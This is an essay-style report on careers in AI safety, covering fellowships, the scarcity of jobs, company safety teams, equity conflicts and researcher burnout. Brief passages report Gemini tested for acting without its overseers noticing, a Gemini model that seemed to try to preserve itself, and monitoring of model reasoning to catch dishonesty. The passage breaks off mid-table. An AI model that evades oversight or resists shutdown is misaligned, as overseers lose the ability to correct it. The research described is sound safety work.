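Academic credentials gradually became more common. In 2018 Open Philanthropy began funding the doctorates of some machine-learning students interested in safety. Conference papers gave people outside the community work they could assess, and programmes now advertise them. MATS, for example, lists more than 215 publications from the last four years, with over 17,000 citations in total.

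More people with advanced degrees also began to apply. In four successive MATS cohorts before summer 2026, the share of applicants with doctoral-level education rose from 20% to 28%. It apparently fell to 8% in summer 2026, but the figures for that cohort omit the education of about a quarter of applicants, and MATS had just changed its application process. Most of the fall may therefore come from a change in what MATS recorded.

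Even so, the main programmes don't insist on a doctorate. Anthropic offers its fellowship to promising technical people "regardless of previous experience". MATS now also runs a residency of six to 24 months for people with their own research agendas, which pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year. It says applicants need neither a PhD nor a long list of publications, because it judges the quality of their work. There are exceptions for work that depends on experience in a subject. Anthropic requires a PhD or equivalent research experience for its *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* post, a four-month job in which philosophers, lawyers, economists and others help to improve how its AI reasons about their fields.

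Above all, employers seem to want a reference from somebody they trust. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. MATS concluded that the interviewees learned more about a candidate from having worked with them, or from a respected colleague's strong endorsement, than from credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references were of little use because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

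A fellowship gives a newcomer three months with a mentor whose opinion employers value, which helps explain why alumni mentioned their CVs almost as often as their skills. A self-taught researcher can still get into AI safety without a degree, and probably has a clearer route than in 2009. But that route usually involves working with one of a small number of known mentors, and someone none of them has supervised may find it hard to prove their ability.

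Many applicants also have ordinary credentials. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) describes a student's applications to several programmes. yeedrag's two referees were a professor with whom yeedrag had written a first-author conference paper and the manager of a summer internship testing AI systems for weaknesses.

### The Anthropic Residency

In November 2026 Anthropic was advertising a residency for professors, company founders and senior engineers. It pays roughly $40,000 to $58,000 for the shortest placement, which lasts six weeks, and $175,000 to $250,000 for the longest, which lasts six months.

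Anthropic is willing to take people who are new to machine learning because it thinks that, as AI models improve, the most important research skill is increasingly choosing an agenda and judging what is worth doing. People who have run a laboratory or a company have practised this for years. They still have to learn the technical side, so residents get a mentor, talks and time to study. One possible mentor, Evan Hubinger, used to work at MIRI.

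Residents will, though, work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined, matched to their interests, rather than choosing freely. This is reasonable for people in their first weeks in a field, but it makes limited use of the judgement Anthropic is hiring them for. Anthropic hopes that by the end of the residency each of them will be able to continue in AI research, there or elsewhere. The senior people who do so could eventually ease a shortage that now affects almost everyone else trying to enter the field.

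### More trainees than jobs

The field appears to be training many more researchers than it can employ. At the growth rate in McAleese's 2025 count, technical AI safety adds about 126 jobs a year. Even if he missed half the field and it is now growing twice as fast, there would be only about 500 new jobs a year for the roughly 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026.

Some of those fellows join more than one programme, some go back to their degrees, and some jobs open up when people leave. Even allowing for this, most fellows probably can't move straight into a research job in the field. MATS can place three-quarters of its alumni partly because it turns away 95% of its applicants.

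According to the people Teichman interviewed, organisations are limited less by money than by a lack of senior researchers to supervise newcomers. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few people before the quality falls. Employers therefore want people who need hardly any supervision, which rules out most of those who have just finished training. Although 87 researchers volunteered to mentor for MATS, a mentor commits to a fellow for twelve weeks, with a research manager to help, whereas an employer has to supervise a new member of staff indefinitely.

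AI may be making the problem worse. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026) that junior positions made up a shrinking share of the company's technical hiring. By August 2026 its AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, and managers were putting more weight on independence and judgement. The study covers the whole company, not just its safety staff, and Anthropic uses AI more heavily than most employers. But Teichman's interviewees expected the same thing. They said senior engineers notice when an AI has written bad code, while junior ones often accept it.

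The best argument for training so many people is that current fellows are the only source of future supervisors. A fellowship also lets both sides find out, with fairly little commitment, whether somebody is suited to the work. This argument is convincing for programmes that keep people long enough to make them independent, as the MATS extension and residency try to do. It's less convincing for adding places on short programmes, whose alumni then compete for the same few supervisors.

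Applicants who don't get in also lose time. If each of the 2,210 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026 spent only three hours on it, they spent more than 6,600 hours in total, or over three years of full-time work. In 2009, Anna Salamon could reasonably tell readers to apply and let the Institute reject them, because they only had to send an email. That advice is harder to defend when applying takes a day or more and 19 out of 20 applicants are rejected.

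MATS tells people to reapply, and says it regularly accepts candidates who have applied many times. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests giving rejected applicants better guidance on where to go next. It sorts programmes into a grid by subject and by how much preparation they require, so that people MATS turns down can find one that suits them. The author used an AI model to fill in the grid and admits that the placements are rough, but a rejected applicant would probably still learn more from it than from a standard email. The grid can't create more jobs for people once they have progressed to the more advanced programmes.

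### Too few founders and managers

Chris Clay thinks the programmes train the wrong mix of people. Clay finished the Non-Trivial Fellowship, a highly selective programme for people who haven't yet started university, with the impression that the next stage would be fairly easy to reach, but the following six months went differently. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* (2025), Clay argued that most people in the field agree research isn't its most neglected career, but almost all the entry programmes are for researchers.

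The people who run MATS largely agree. Its report on the 23 interviews divides staff into types. "Iterators" carry out experiments quickly within an existing agenda, "Connectors" come up with new agendas, and "Amplifiers" manage projects and help other people's research have an effect. Employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but demand for Amplifiers was already growing. Most of the technical organisations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. In an interview with Into AI Safety, Ryan Kidd of MATS spoke of Amplifiers as an opportunity most people in the field were missing.

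These are employers' forecasts and might be wrong. A commenter on the report asked whether anyone had checked how accurate its 2024 predecessor had proved, since people could train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never appeared. The reply was that MATS hadn't formally checked, but the types still seemed sound.

Research fellowships already produce some founders. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety start-up, and according to *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* these start-ups include Apollo Research and Timaeus. A founder who has done research is more likely to recognise good research, so a fellowship may be better preparation for founding an organisation than it looks. Fellowships won't help people who would be excellent at running an organisation but can't pass a machine-learning test.

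Programmes have begun to offer them places. In 2026 MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders, and cleverhack lists a GovAI fellowship in London for people who work in communications, policy, operations and programme management. These directly address Clay's complaint, but only on a small scale so far, since research fellows still far outnumber all the others.

It's also unclear how much a fellowship can teach a manager. A research fellow can finish a paper in twelve weeks, and a mentor can judge it. Someone learning to run an organisation needs one to practise on, and may not find out for a year whether a decision about staff was good. For some of these jobs, hiring experienced people from other fields would probably be quicker than training new ones, but AI safety organisations would have to trust references from people they don't know.

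### What the tests can measure

A programme with more than 2,000 applicants needs tests it can mark quickly, and coding and mathematics are easy to mark. The people Teichman interviewed regarded research taste as perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to teach. Some said even a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision, so a test that takes an afternoon is unlikely to do better.

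MATS has tried to measure research taste with a work test, which was optional for each stream. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of the roughly 600 people who reached the mentors in summer 2026 took it. One possible result was "Cheated", for applicants MATS caught misusing AI tools.

MATS is also checking its own selection process, which few employers do. Its *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* sets out to compare the central scores with the mentors' choices. But agreement would show only that the scores pick people mentors like, and mentors may have the same blind spots as the people who designed the tests. Later publications are a more independent measure, though MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* warns that they are a narrow one. An alumna who persuades a company not to release a dangerous model may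 have nothing to publish.

No analysis of past fellows can show how rejected applicants would have done. If MATS admits only people with high coding scores, it can't learn from them whether someone with a low score and an original idea would have succeeded. It could find out by admitting a few such people in each cohort and following their progress, though this would leave fewer places for safer candidates.

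Commitment to the cause still matters in the process. Applicants to MATS describe their motivation on the first form, and MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* lists "mission alignment" among the qualities that mentors rate once fellows arrive, along with skill in the subject, knowledge of AI safety and how well they carry out research. However, the formula for choosing which applicants the mentors see has no separate score for mission alignment.

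## Salaried safety teams inside AI companies

Many people who train in AI safety hope to join the salaried safety team of a company that builds the most advanced AI. The best-known teams are at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their members can study systems that outsiders can't, and they earn far more than the Singularity Institute ever paid. But many people in the field consider these companies dangerous.

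### The first teams

DeepMind opened in London in 2010, when hardly anyone outside the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute worked on AI safety. According to Rohin Shah, who leads the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, its founders were already interested in the subject, though being associated with it could only hurt their prospects (*AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, 2025). DeepMind has had a safety team since 2016 and later ran two, described in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*. One studied how to stop an AI from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes. The other tried to make AI do what people want even when people can't easily tell what that is. Shah's team grew out of these two.

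McAleese also dates the start of OpenAI's safety research to 2016. That year Dario Amodei, then at Google, co-wrote the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It discussed problems such as how to stop a machine from causing damage as a side effect of its task, or from trying something dangerous in order to learn. An engineer could work on these problems without believing that AI might kill everyone, which probably made it easier for companies to hire people for safety work.

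Amodei became OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela became its vice-president of safety and policy. According to Contrary Research, they founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues from OpenAI. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, a critical history, recounts that they left after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's executives and said they wanted to put safety first. Leading figures in the safety community recommended that engineers apply to Anthropic, and wealthy allies invested in it. The critic complains that Anthropic later turned from internal research and cautious demonstrations to selling its models, including to the military.

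### How big the teams are

In 2024 one of DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in a reply under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* that the size of its safety teams could reasonably be put at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. The teams had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. In 2025 McAleese counted 30 technical safety staff at DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

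Olson's March 2026 estimate is much higher. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises her column, gives roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%. Around 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. OpenAI's safety staff can hardly have grown from 15 to 200 in a few months, so most of the gap must come from different definitions of safety work.

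The boundary is also getting harder to draw. Shah and Farquhar (2026), two DeepMind researchers, report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their team used to do much of the company's work on severe risks, but that a huge number of teams across Google now share it. An engineer who spends a third of her time on a safety monitor may not be included in any count of safety staff.

### What a company safety researcher does

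At DeepMind, researchers mostly choose their own projects. In 2025 they had to persuade Shah that a project could plausibly make AI safer, and find enough colleagues to work on it. People working on risk assessments had less choice. Shah guessed that his own views determined about half of the team's priorities, though he called the number made up.

Shah used to think the team should do whatever research seemed most important. By 2025 he preferred work that Google would eventually build into its systems, or that only a company with the best models and a lot of computing power could do. He also favoured what he called "roofshots", fairly obvious work that somebody has to foresee and do well, over attempts at a breakthrough. Yudkowsky, by contrast, believed the problem would take more genius than any earlier discovery.

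The team has since started working on problems that matter for the current version of Gemini, Google's main AI model. It used to avoid them because it thought they were a poor guide to future dangers. Shah and Farquhar now think that today's models may resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so a method that works on Gemini has a good chance of working on those too. Their reasoning is sound if powerful AI arrives soon. It also suits their employer, and an outsider can't easily tell how much each consideration influenced the change.

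Safety work affects a model's release in several ways. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets out levels of dangerous ability and the precautions the company should take at each. Before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, staff from several teams tested how well the model could manipulate people, help with cyberattacks, and act without its overseers noticing. Shah and Farquhar's team also helped build "probes", small programs that check a model's internal signals for signs of misuse. Installing them was complicated because they interact with so much of the system that runs Gemini, and it helped that Google had started well before it needed them.

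When a Gemini model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, DeepMind's safety team investigated and found that ambiguous instructions explained its behaviour. Researchers also read the reasoning that models write out before they answer. The team's experiments supported its argument that a model can leave out its real reasons when a task is easy, but needs the written steps when a task is hard. The team was responding to critics who had argued that this reasoning was often misleading and therefore useless for catching a dishonest AI. It is now preparing for future models that reason without writing anything a person can read.

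Companies don't let their researchers publish everything. DeepMind's team has published little of its work on precautions against misuse, and hasn't yet published most of its recent experiments on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which is right. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff there searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was correct. He thought this discouraged people from starting projects they might never be allowed to publish.

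That is one anonymous person's recollection, and OpenAI still advertises for people to do publishable research, which is among the duties in Teal's copy of one listing, *Researcher, Alignment Science*. But even a fairly light review can distort what the public learns if it is applied mainly to bad news, as the former employee's account suggests it was.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, negotiated his terms before he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains that he needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. If he found he could no longer write as much as he wanted, he planned to treat that as a strong reason to leave.

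### Whom the companies want

Job listings only partly support the view, held in 2026 by some people who followed them, that AI companies were mostly hiring staff to test and evaluate models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* job combines evaluation with using real incidents to train AI agents to behave better. Other OpenAI safety research listings are for oversight and system mitigations, pretraining safety and frontier risk mitigations. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* covers assessments before release, but also methods for supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors, and research on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration.

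Testing is therefore a large part of the work, but companies seem just as keen to hire people who can fix the problems that testing reveals. The listings don't show how many people do each job. Epoch AI's *AI lab job postings* points out that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or to none.

The companies differ in how much they ask applicants to believe. OpenAI welcomes people with no safety experience, including those who only recently decided that safety matters. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026), DeepMind's advertisement, lists "mission alignment" first among the qualities the team wants. Team members believe that AGI might come soon and could threaten humanity's existence, and that "we have a responsibility to do something about it". Applicants whose careers don't already show this concern have to explain why they want to change direction. All applicants can use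 AI coding agents in every engineering interview, and the team expects most who don't to fail.

Anthropic's listing requires less belief, only that applicants care about the impacts of AI. But Anthropic also wants people who "pick up slack, even if it goes outside your job description". Wentworth's readers admired a similar quality in the intern who sorted out a complaint that no department would handle. Amodei gives talks at company meetings twice a month, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), relaying a Washington Post article, reports that these talks are jokingly known as "Dario Vision Quests".

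So the sense of mission has survived in these companies, and DeepMind makes it a hiring criterion, though a job advertisement is weak evidence of what staff feel after three years there. The responsibility has also changed, because it now belongs to a team with a manager. Harry told Hermione that telling McGonagall wasn't enough. A DeepMind researcher who spots a danger can object, and Farquhar and Shah promise that colleagues will listen, but Google decides whether to release the model.

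### Pay and shares

The table gives the yearly salaries in several 2026 job listings. All of these jobs also include equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to buy them.

| Job | Salary |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000 to $500,000 |
| OpenAI, agent safety | $380,000 to $500,000 |
| OpenAI, alignment | $295,000 to $500,000 |
| OpenAI, frontier risk mitigations | $295,000 to $445,000 |
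| OpenAI, alignment science | $250,000 to $445,000 |

Nonprofits pay less than AI companies. The MATS residency pays around half of what Anthropic does, not counting shares. A commenter on Carlsmith's post found that the fifth-highest-paid employee in Open Philanthropy's public tax filing for 2023 earned about $184,000, though the filing left out staff employed through a separate company. Government salaries are more tightly capped. The general pay scale for US federal employees had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025, although agencies can pay some specialists more.

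Shares can be worth more than the salary, and they usually "vest": employees receive them bit by bit over several years and lose the rest if they leave. Suppose a researcher joins with $800,000 of shares that vest evenly over four years. If the price triples in her first year, the three-quarters that haven't vested are then worth $1.8 million, which she loses if she resigns. If she then recommends delaying a new model's release because it may be unsafe, and the delay cuts the share price by 10%, her unvested shares alone lose $180,000 in value.

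A safety researcher employed by an AI company may not notice if her job affects her judgement. Evidence about the safety of an AI model is often ambiguous, and it's easy for people to interpret it in the way that suits them.

Giving the money away doesn't remove the problem, because an employee who wants none of it for herself still has a reason to hope that the share price rises. A commenter on Carlsmith's post reported that Anthropic matches some employees' donations of shares. Relatively early staff could pledge up to half of their equity and get a three-to-one match, while later staff got a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Under those terms, an early employee who donates $1 million of shares can direct $4 million to charity.

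Carlsmith accepted his equity for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave, and to consider giving up the shares later. He also doubted that safety staff should be the only ones to refuse equity. If they earned much less than colleagues who make AI more powerful, researchers who care about both safety and money would have a reason to do that work instead. Companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash, which seems better for anyone who judges whether a model is safe.

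Anthropic's leaders worry about money too. By August 2026 the company was asking job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). It then sold shares to the public, which created hundreds of millionaires, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). The interview question may put off a few people who only want the money, but most candidates can guess which answer the company wants.

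### Should people who fear AI work for these companies?

People who recommend joining usually begin with the resources a company can offer. Farquhar and Shah argue that their team has the latest models, information about how Google made them, and enough computing power for research that would be hard to do elsewhere. The team is also well funded. In 2025 Shah wasn't sure whether Open Philanthropy had spent more on technical AGI safety than Google had spent on this one team. But Transformer reports that some AI company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do.

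Carlsmith instead emphasizes the influence an AI company can have. It can show its rivals how to test for danger, publish credible evidence of what it finds, and support regulation that other companies oppose. Outsiders can ask for these things but can't do them as convincingly. He feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is less sure than he would like that the company does more good than harm, but he thinks a person can do good safety work even in a company that does harm overall.

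One objection is that safety staff make a dangerous company look responsible. Transformer calls this "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of catastrophe and then reassure the public that they are doing the research to prevent it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes a complaint that 80,000 Hours sends readers to these jobs without enough warning. A commenter asked whether it would be better if nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind worked on safety, or if the companies filled the posts with people who worried less. This is a good reply to anyone who wants the teams to disappear, but it is less helpful to a talented researcher choosing between a company and a nonprofit, because the company will have a safety team whether or not she joins.

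Shah answers the charge of safety-washing by pointing out that nobody in 2010 could have gained much by pretending to care about AGI safety. This is good evidence that DeepMind's founders were sincere, but a team that began sincerely can still help a company's public relations sixteen years later. Carlsmith tried to limit the damage by publishing his disagreements. He thinks the technology has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

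Critics also fear that safety research makes AI more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as safety research. It then helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use, and brought in money for building bigger models. Other companies would probably have found a way to do this, but perhaps later. Researchers can reduce the risk by choosing topics with less commercial value, although DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction, towards work on Gemini.

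The companies may also influence people who don't work for them. *Akash's Shortform* argues that many newcomers hope to work at one of these companies someday, and correctly expect that a reputation for criticising them would ruin their chances. The people best qualified to examine a company's safety plans would then have a reason to keep quiet. It's difficult to measure how often this happens, because the withheld criticism isn't published.

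Existing staff sometimes speak out. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when the researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the risks, important colleagues who were staying publicly endorsed it. Evan Hubinger, who manages safety researchers there, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Anthropic evidently tolerates a lot of alarm from its employees. But this doesn't answer Akash's point, because a senior researcher with a secure reputation can take the risk of speaking out more easily than a student who wants a first job.

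Supporters and critics disagree most about whether employees could get a company to stop. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic might one day need to drop out of the race by itself, and wishes he were more confident that it would. A commenter quoted an interview with Holden Karnofsky, who criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012 and now works at Anthropic. Speaking for himself, Karnofsky said he would want to stop if an AI was capable of unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to do it. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether a pause might lead to regulation or persuade other companies to pause too. He declined to say in advance what level of ability would make him stop.

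That is a sensible way to think about a political decision, but it gives employees and the public little to hold a company to. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers feel trapped, because less careful people will take their company's place if it stops, and the researchers may take part in enormous harm if it continues. He left for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI companies' systems, because he thinks governments won't restrain the companies while nobody outside can see what the companies are doing. He argues convincingly for outside checks, but his argument doesn't show that everyone should leave, since METR depends on people inside the companies to tell it the truth.

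### From universities to companies

Less than a decade ago a university could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. By 2025 a leading model needed more than 100,000, as well as a large team of expensive engineers. Companies also keep the inner workings of their best models secret, so many researchers feel they have to join one to do relevant work. Higher pay attracts them too. A typical doctoral student in computer science lives on about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff.

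Transformer describes this as safety research moving from universities to companies and well-funded nonprofits. That is true of AI research in general, but less true of work on catastrophic risk, which universities never dominated. Yudkowsky's institute was a nonprofit from the start, and until recently most academics considered the subject very fringe, according to David Krueger, a professor in Montreal. University departments now have plenty of students who want to study it, but have trouble keeping people who could teach them.

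Several well-known AI professors left for companies in the first seven months of 2026, some on leave from their universities. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese report by 张 based on an article in The Information, quotes the Berkeley professor Joey Gonzalez, who expects most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. He admitted that if he had a company's resources, he would find it very hard to return to working with students who had hardly any equipment.

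The public loses independent experts and some of what these people would have published. Chandar and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argue that society may be left without the knowledge it needs to govern what the companies build. If the best-informed people all work for AI companies, a legislator who wants to know whether a model is dangerous has to ask someone who may lose money by saying yes, rather than a professor with no stake in the answer, as she once could.

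Academic research has its own weaknesses. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI, and some overworked reviewers now let a chatbot write their reviews. But outside reviewers can catch mistakes that friends miss. Many AI safety researchers live, work and socialise together in the San Francisco area and London, so a popular idea can spread among them before a sceptic has looked at it.

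Company safety teams share some of their advantages with outsiders. Some former members of DeepMind's safety team now work at Britain's state AI institute, and the team has advised more than 70 outside projects in two years, often on research that doesn't require a company's secret models. Work that relies on those models mostly stays inside the companies, including much of the research that would show whether a company's precautions are good enough.

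## What drives people, and what wears them out

Jessica Taylor joined MIRI in 2015 to work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. She turned down a better-paid job in machine-learning research at Google. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) gives several reasons for her choice. She thought alignment probably mattered much more for the future of the world than whatever she would do at Google. Her colleagues would be bright, ambitious people who took the Sequences seriously. The research was also fun, at least for a while, because it turned conversations she already enjoyed into rigorous mathematics.

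Interesting work and good colleagues drew people to AI safety even when it meant a pay cut. It often no longer does, but a sense of destiny still draws people in. In a 2026 podcast from 80,000 Hours, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, recalled the high she felt when she first became convinced that humanity was in danger, because she had learned something important that few people took seriously and could do something about it. Her guest, Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, thought this was common. People like having special knowledge that affects the fate of the world, and it can give them a purpose and a community. Rodriguez had told herself that she worked hard purely to have an impact, but on reflection she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to think well of her.

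The two settings differ more in how much depends on a single belief. A researcher at an AI company who begins to doubt that her project will make AI safer still has a salary, a team and probably an interesting problem. For some people in the early circle, the belief that their work might save the world gave them a duty, friends and much of their self-respect, so doubting the work threatened all of these. A commenter on Taylor's post had once argued with a committed effective altruist and started to feel almost bad about it, because the argument called the man's whole life into question. When the same commenter suggested to some unemployed programmers that they start a company, one would do it only if the company worked on alignment, because everything else seemed irrelevant.

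### Taylor's breakdown

During 2017 the leaders of MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) came to expect human-level AI sooner, and MIRI began keeping much of its research secret. Taylor recalls that MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on. When she wanted to publish an estimate of when AI would arrive, people discouraged her because they thought serious public discussion of the date might make AI arrive sooner.

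Taylor felt more and more that "it was uniquely my job to solve the problem" of alignment, because nobody else seemed able to and she had special skills. In October 2017 she had a psychotic breakdown, which also involved psychedelic drugs she took to try to fix several psychological problems at once. She believed that she was evil and had destroyed parts of the world, and for days she was afraid to move in case she hurt someone. She spent one or two weeks in a psychiatric hospital, followed by months of severe depression. According to Taylor, at least three other people in the circle immediately around MIRI and CFAR also went into psychiatric hospitals, and at least one of them had worked at MIRI for a significant time.

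Taylor's follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), connects her delusions to her job. (An infohazard is information that could do harm if it spread.) She had learned to see herself as extremely powerful and likely to cause immense damage by default. Her work included thinking about whether someone might make an AI torture vast numbers of people, and in her psychosis she imagined she had created hell. She had spent more than a year hearing that something as simple as a blog post could help destroy the world, and she came to believe her thoughts could too.

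Few people who feel responsible for the world become psychotic, but Harry's version of heroic responsibility points towards what Taylor believed. If every disaster you fail to prevent is your fault, then someone who tries and fails to prevent human extinction is guiltier than any dictator. Some LessWrong members would take on the job without accepting the blame. Someone who volunteers to protect a building from heavy rain doesn't have to believe they caused the rain, though that is probably harder to remember when failure means everyone dies.

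### Arguments about the cause

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander offered a different explanation in the comments on Taylor's first post. He wrote that most of the people who had broken down, including Taylor, had been involved with a group around Michael Vassar, a former head of the Singularity Institute, or with an offshoot of it. He accused the group of making people paranoid about MIRI and persuading them to take a lot of drugs. Alexander admitted that he lacked hard evidence for some of this, and he later partly corrected his account after talking to Vassar, who disputed the accusation. The two agreed that a cluster of related cases had occurred around 2017 in one part of the community, and that Vassar may not have been a central member of it. Alexander still suspected that some of Vassar's ideas had played a part.

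Taylor replied in *Occupational Infohazards* that she had taken psychedelics before she talked much with Vassar, and that he was only a small part of what had influenced her. At least two former MIRI employees who had little contact with him or with the offshoot had also become psychotic. She blamed how the organisations worked more than any individual.

Nate Soares, then one of MIRI's leaders, thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered but had misunderstood him. She recalled him saying that "we" needed a plan to save the world. Soares said he had meant humanity, but she had perhaps taken it to mean MIRI. He had tried to clear this up at the time, but thought he might not have succeeded. If he's right, Taylor may have believed that saving the world was up to a few dozen people at most, including her.

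A colleague who was at MIRI for almost exactly the same period accepted more of Taylor's account. This person agreed that people around MIRI and CFAR had major mental health problems significantly more often than other people, and thought scrupulosity (an excessive fear of doing wrong) about AI was common to several of the breakdowns. But the colleague didn't remember the secrecy being as strict as Taylor described, and had stayed close to family and to friends from social dancing. One of CFAR's leaders admitted steering the staff with stories about how particular tasks would help save the world. This leader thought the staff had gone along with it partly because it let everyone feel important.

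Other commenters asked how common such problems are elsewhere. They discussed a study that combined surveys of more than 23,000 doctoral students and found that 24% had significant symptoms of depression. With depression this common among doctoral students, MIRI can't be assumed to be the cause whenever a researcher is unhappy. But the study is little help in judging psychosis, which is far rarer, and nobody had counted how many people belonged to the circle in 2017, so nobody can calculate a rate to compare.

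Drugs, lack of sleep, secrecy and a shared social life were all involved, so it's impossible to say how much harm the belief in a unique mission did by itself. The colleague's comment is the best evidence that the belief did some harm, because it came from someone who disagreed with Taylor about other things. Taylor didn't regret going to MIRI, and had no reason to think that Google or a university would have been better for her.

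A few people, whom others call the Zizians after their leader, broke away from CFAR's circle because they thought it was corrupt. Taylor had the impression that the group selected for very scrupulous people. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, describes the Zizians as an allegedly homicidal group whose shared mission is to stop the rise of AI. Even if the allegation is true, it concerns a handful of people who had rejected the institutions around them, so it would be very little evidence of how heroic responsibility affects most people who believe in it.

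### "Replacing Guilt"

Soares also wrote "Replacing Guilt", a long series of essays that is the community's best-known advice on caring about the world without making yourself miserable. In the opening essay, *Replacing guilt*, he describes people who binge-watch television, feel terrible about it, and use that feeling to get something done the next day. He also describes people who feel guilty whenever they stop working before they collapse from exhaustion. Soares thinks motivating yourself this way is "both unhealthy and inefficient", and says it is common, especially among effective altruists.

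Soares's argument in *Don't steer with guilt*, later in the series, shows the inefficiency most clearly. He describes guilt as a threat you attach to things you don't want to do. If the threat works, you don't do them and never feel guilty. If a researcher breaks a promise to a colleague, feels awful, and never does it again, her guilt has worked. But if she feels guilty every Sunday for taking the day off, the threat fails dozens of times a year and only makes her Sundays worse.

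The series begins by arguing that people can care about things larger than themselves. Soares then asks readers to drop their obligations and notice where they would put their effort if there were nothing they "should" be doing. Later essays describe ways to stay motivated without guilt, and treat a failure as information about what to do next. Three readers told Soares that he had broken their motivation, including one who had become less able to care about their work and another who could no longer force themselves to do it. He saw this as partly intended, though he also meant to replace the old motive with a better one. Akash, who had studied psychology for several years, thought at least a fifth of the people they knew should read the whole series.

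It's less clear that the series makes the task smaller. A reader who drops every obligation and finds they don't want to work on AI is free to stop, which Harry would hardly allow. But on the contents page of *Replacing Guilt*, Soares writes that "we will be measured only by what actually happens", and advises readers to choose whichever action seems most likely to lead to a good future. He has removed the blame but kept the demanding standard that Harry set for Hermione. This could be a great relief to someone tormented by blame, as Taylor was, but it gives a person who cares enormously about human survival no way to judge when they have done enough for the day.

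Greenberg gave Rodriguez a more practical answer. Olympic athletes care about winning, he said, but they still take days off because constant strain would injure them. Rodriguez also summarises a related point, that fear prepares people for short bursts of urgent action but does harm if it lasts for years. Yudkowsky gave similar advice on staffing in 2000. These are good reasons to rest, but they all justify rest by the work it makes possible, so someone who follows them may still spend a holiday wondering whether it is improving their performance.

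Professional help can also go wrong in this field. In a common cognitive behavioural therapy exercise, anxious people list the evidence for and against whatever worries them, and often find that the worry was exaggerated. Greenberg warns that this doesn't help someone who has already studied the evidence on AI and thinks the danger is real. Some people have therefore proposed a network of therapists who know the subject. People may not be using all the help that is available. One directory for effective altruists lists about 80 providers, but a coach who had worked in the community for nearly five years had received only about a dozen enquiries from it outside conferences.

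### How stressed are people now?

The most relevant survey was Greenberg's own, in 2026. Clearer Thinking posted an open invitation to anyone who worked on high-impact problems or used to, and promised anonymity. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers. According to 80,000 Hours, very few respondents seemed to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, but most found the work psychologically difficult. The median respondent ticked six kinds of difficulty from a list that included imposter syndrome, the fear that you aren't good enough and that others will find out. Just over half said such problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately.

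Kelly Bene, a commenter from outside the field, suspected that people in AI safety were blaming the prospect of the end of the world for problems that are normal in competitive work. He used an AI chatbot to find comparable figures for young academics, some of which are in the table.

| Difficulty | 2026 survey | Academics early in their careers |
|---|---|---|
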